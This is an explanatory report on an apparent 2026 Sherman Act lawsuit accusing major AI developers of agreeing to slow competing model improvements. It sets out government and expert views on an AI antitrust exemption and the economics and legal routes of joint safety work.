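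On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents. The complaint treats Amodei's essay as the offer and Altman's response as the acceptance, and it does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) identifies paying subscribers as the people a slowdown might harm.

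Congress had considered an AI antitrust exemption before the dispute became public. Senators secured a narrow one in the annual defence bill earlier in 2026, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), but no exemption had become law when the consumers sued.

The US government has been hostile to AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration accuses the companies of trying to protect their position, and describes the exemption they seek as broad. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both more safety regulation and an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

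A slowdown could raise the companies' profits as well as improve safety. Suppose four developers each have to spend 30 on a new model that mostly wins customers from the other three. If all four agree to delay it, each saves most of the 30, and customers wait longer for something better. The agreement would have the same replacement effect as an acquisition.

An agreement among the leaders to slow down would not by itself protect them from competition, because smaller developers outside it could catch up. The leaders would entrench themselves if regulation also held back everyone else, or if they shared research with one another and excluded newcomers. Ferguson's suspicion of the two requests together is therefore better founded than an objection to the exemption alone.

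Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, opposed an antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the authorities. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) quotes one who warns that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that limit competition. Another cites the Supreme Court's 1978 *Professional Engineers* decision, in which an engineers' society argued that without its ban on competitive bidding, low prices would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous.

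Companies can lawfully do some joint safety work. They can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, or write technical standards through an independent body. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that these routes leave more room for joint work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Companies can easily use them to share test methods or warnings about attacks, but not to agree to delay a model, because the delay itself restricts competition.

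Section 1 applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a developer that lawfully bought a rival could slow both companies' projects without breaking it. The purchase would reduce the variety of safety standards and employers more than an agreed slowdown would, because under an agreement both companies would still exist and could compete again when it ended.
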